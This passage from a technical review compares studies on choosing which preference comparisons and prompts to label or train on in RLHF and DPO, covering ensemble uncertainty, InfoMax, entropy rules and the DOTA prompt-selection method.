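Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's stored human comparisons, using a frozen Gemma 2 model with a trainable linear head. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons it selected predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained using random selection or four other rules. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly, while choosing the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and later caught up. The simpler rule's reward models were also better at picking the best of eight responses,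 but some differences were too small to be statistically clear. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy or establish how improvements in the reward model affect alignment.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in where the responses came from, what the rule measured and which model learned from the labels.

| Study | Pool of responses | What the rule used | What learned from the labels | Main measure | Compared with random selection |
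|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Current policy | Variance across an ensemble | A reward model, which trained the policy | Win rate with a simulated annotator | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Thirty other models | Ensemble scores and their uncertainty | A DPO policy and a separate reward model | Benchmarks | Uncertainty worse for DPO, large gaps better |
| Oh and colleagues | Current policy | Policy entropy and implied margin | A DPO policy | Win rate and benchmarks | No consistent gain |
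| Zhao and Jun | Stored pairs | Width of the interval and estimated gap | A linear reward model | Accuracy on human comparisons | Better |

The most important difference is probably between the pairs that the annotator labels and the pairs that train the policy. In DPO they are the same, so each pair has to be both informative to label and good to train on. The method from Asghari and colleagues sends uncertain pairs to the annotator, but the annotator has labelled only a quarter of the pairs in each policy update. The other three quarters combine high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, using the reward model's latest scores.

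This would explain why selecting by variance worked well for Google DeepMind while InfoMax worked badly for DPO. For reward models, InfoMax scored about as well as random selection. The pool of responses also matters, because a search for uncertainty can favour weak and erratic models when thirty models supply the responses, whereas responses that all come from the current policy are more alike in quality. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately.

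Oh and colleagues tested a selection rule that relies on the policy's own entropy and scores, not on an ensemble of reward models, so their results don't contradict either study. They note that other selection rules might behave differently in online DPO.

If a pair is useful for training but its label is predictable, a developer may not need to pay for the label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) trains on the model's own prediction when the model is confident about which response people prefer, and requests labels only for the other pairs. DeltaQwen's success with DPO also shows that training can work well without any new labels. The risk is that no judge checks the model's confident errors, including those that all the reward models in an ensemble share. Labelling some random pairs as well gives the developer a chance to find these errors.

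### Selecting prompts

Most of this evidence concerns which responses to compare, not which prompts to use. Asghari et al. and Melikidze et al. collected one comparison for every prompt they processed, and both name prompt selection as future work. The entropy rule in Muldrew et al. and Oh et al. does choose prompts, but high entropy does not mean a prompt is rare or that the model answers it badly.

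A method called DOTA, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, selects prompts before the policy writes any responses to them. It sorts the prompts into clusters by content, and the policy answers a few from a cluster at a time. A fixed reward model labels the pairs, and each pair receives the score

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

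which is high when the policy is more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. DOTA then draws more prompts from clusters with high average scores, plus a bonus for clusters it has rarely sampled. Using 30% of the prompts in each round, it matched training on all of them with about a third of the compute. This saves computation but not human labels, because the reward model already exists.

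Response length also affects the score. Longer responses usually have lower total probabilities, so a pair tends to score higher when the preferred response is longer. DOTA may therefore favour topics on which the reward model gives longer answers higher rewards.

The bonus could help with rare prompts, because it depends on how often DOTA has sampled a cluster, not on how many prompts the cluster contains. DOTA would sample a rare topic early, provided the topic has its own cluster. None of these studies measures performance on rare prompts separately, so it isn't known whether any of the rules improves it.

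There is also little evidence from real annotators. Christiano and colleagues had people judge selected comparisons, but between short clips of robots and games. Zhao and Jun selected from comparisons that people had already labelled, so they could not collect another label for a difficult pair. Asghari and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues used reward models or language models as judges. With human judges, selecting for uncertainty may also use much of the annotation budget on pairs that annotators disagree about, as Gleave and Irving suspected their method did.
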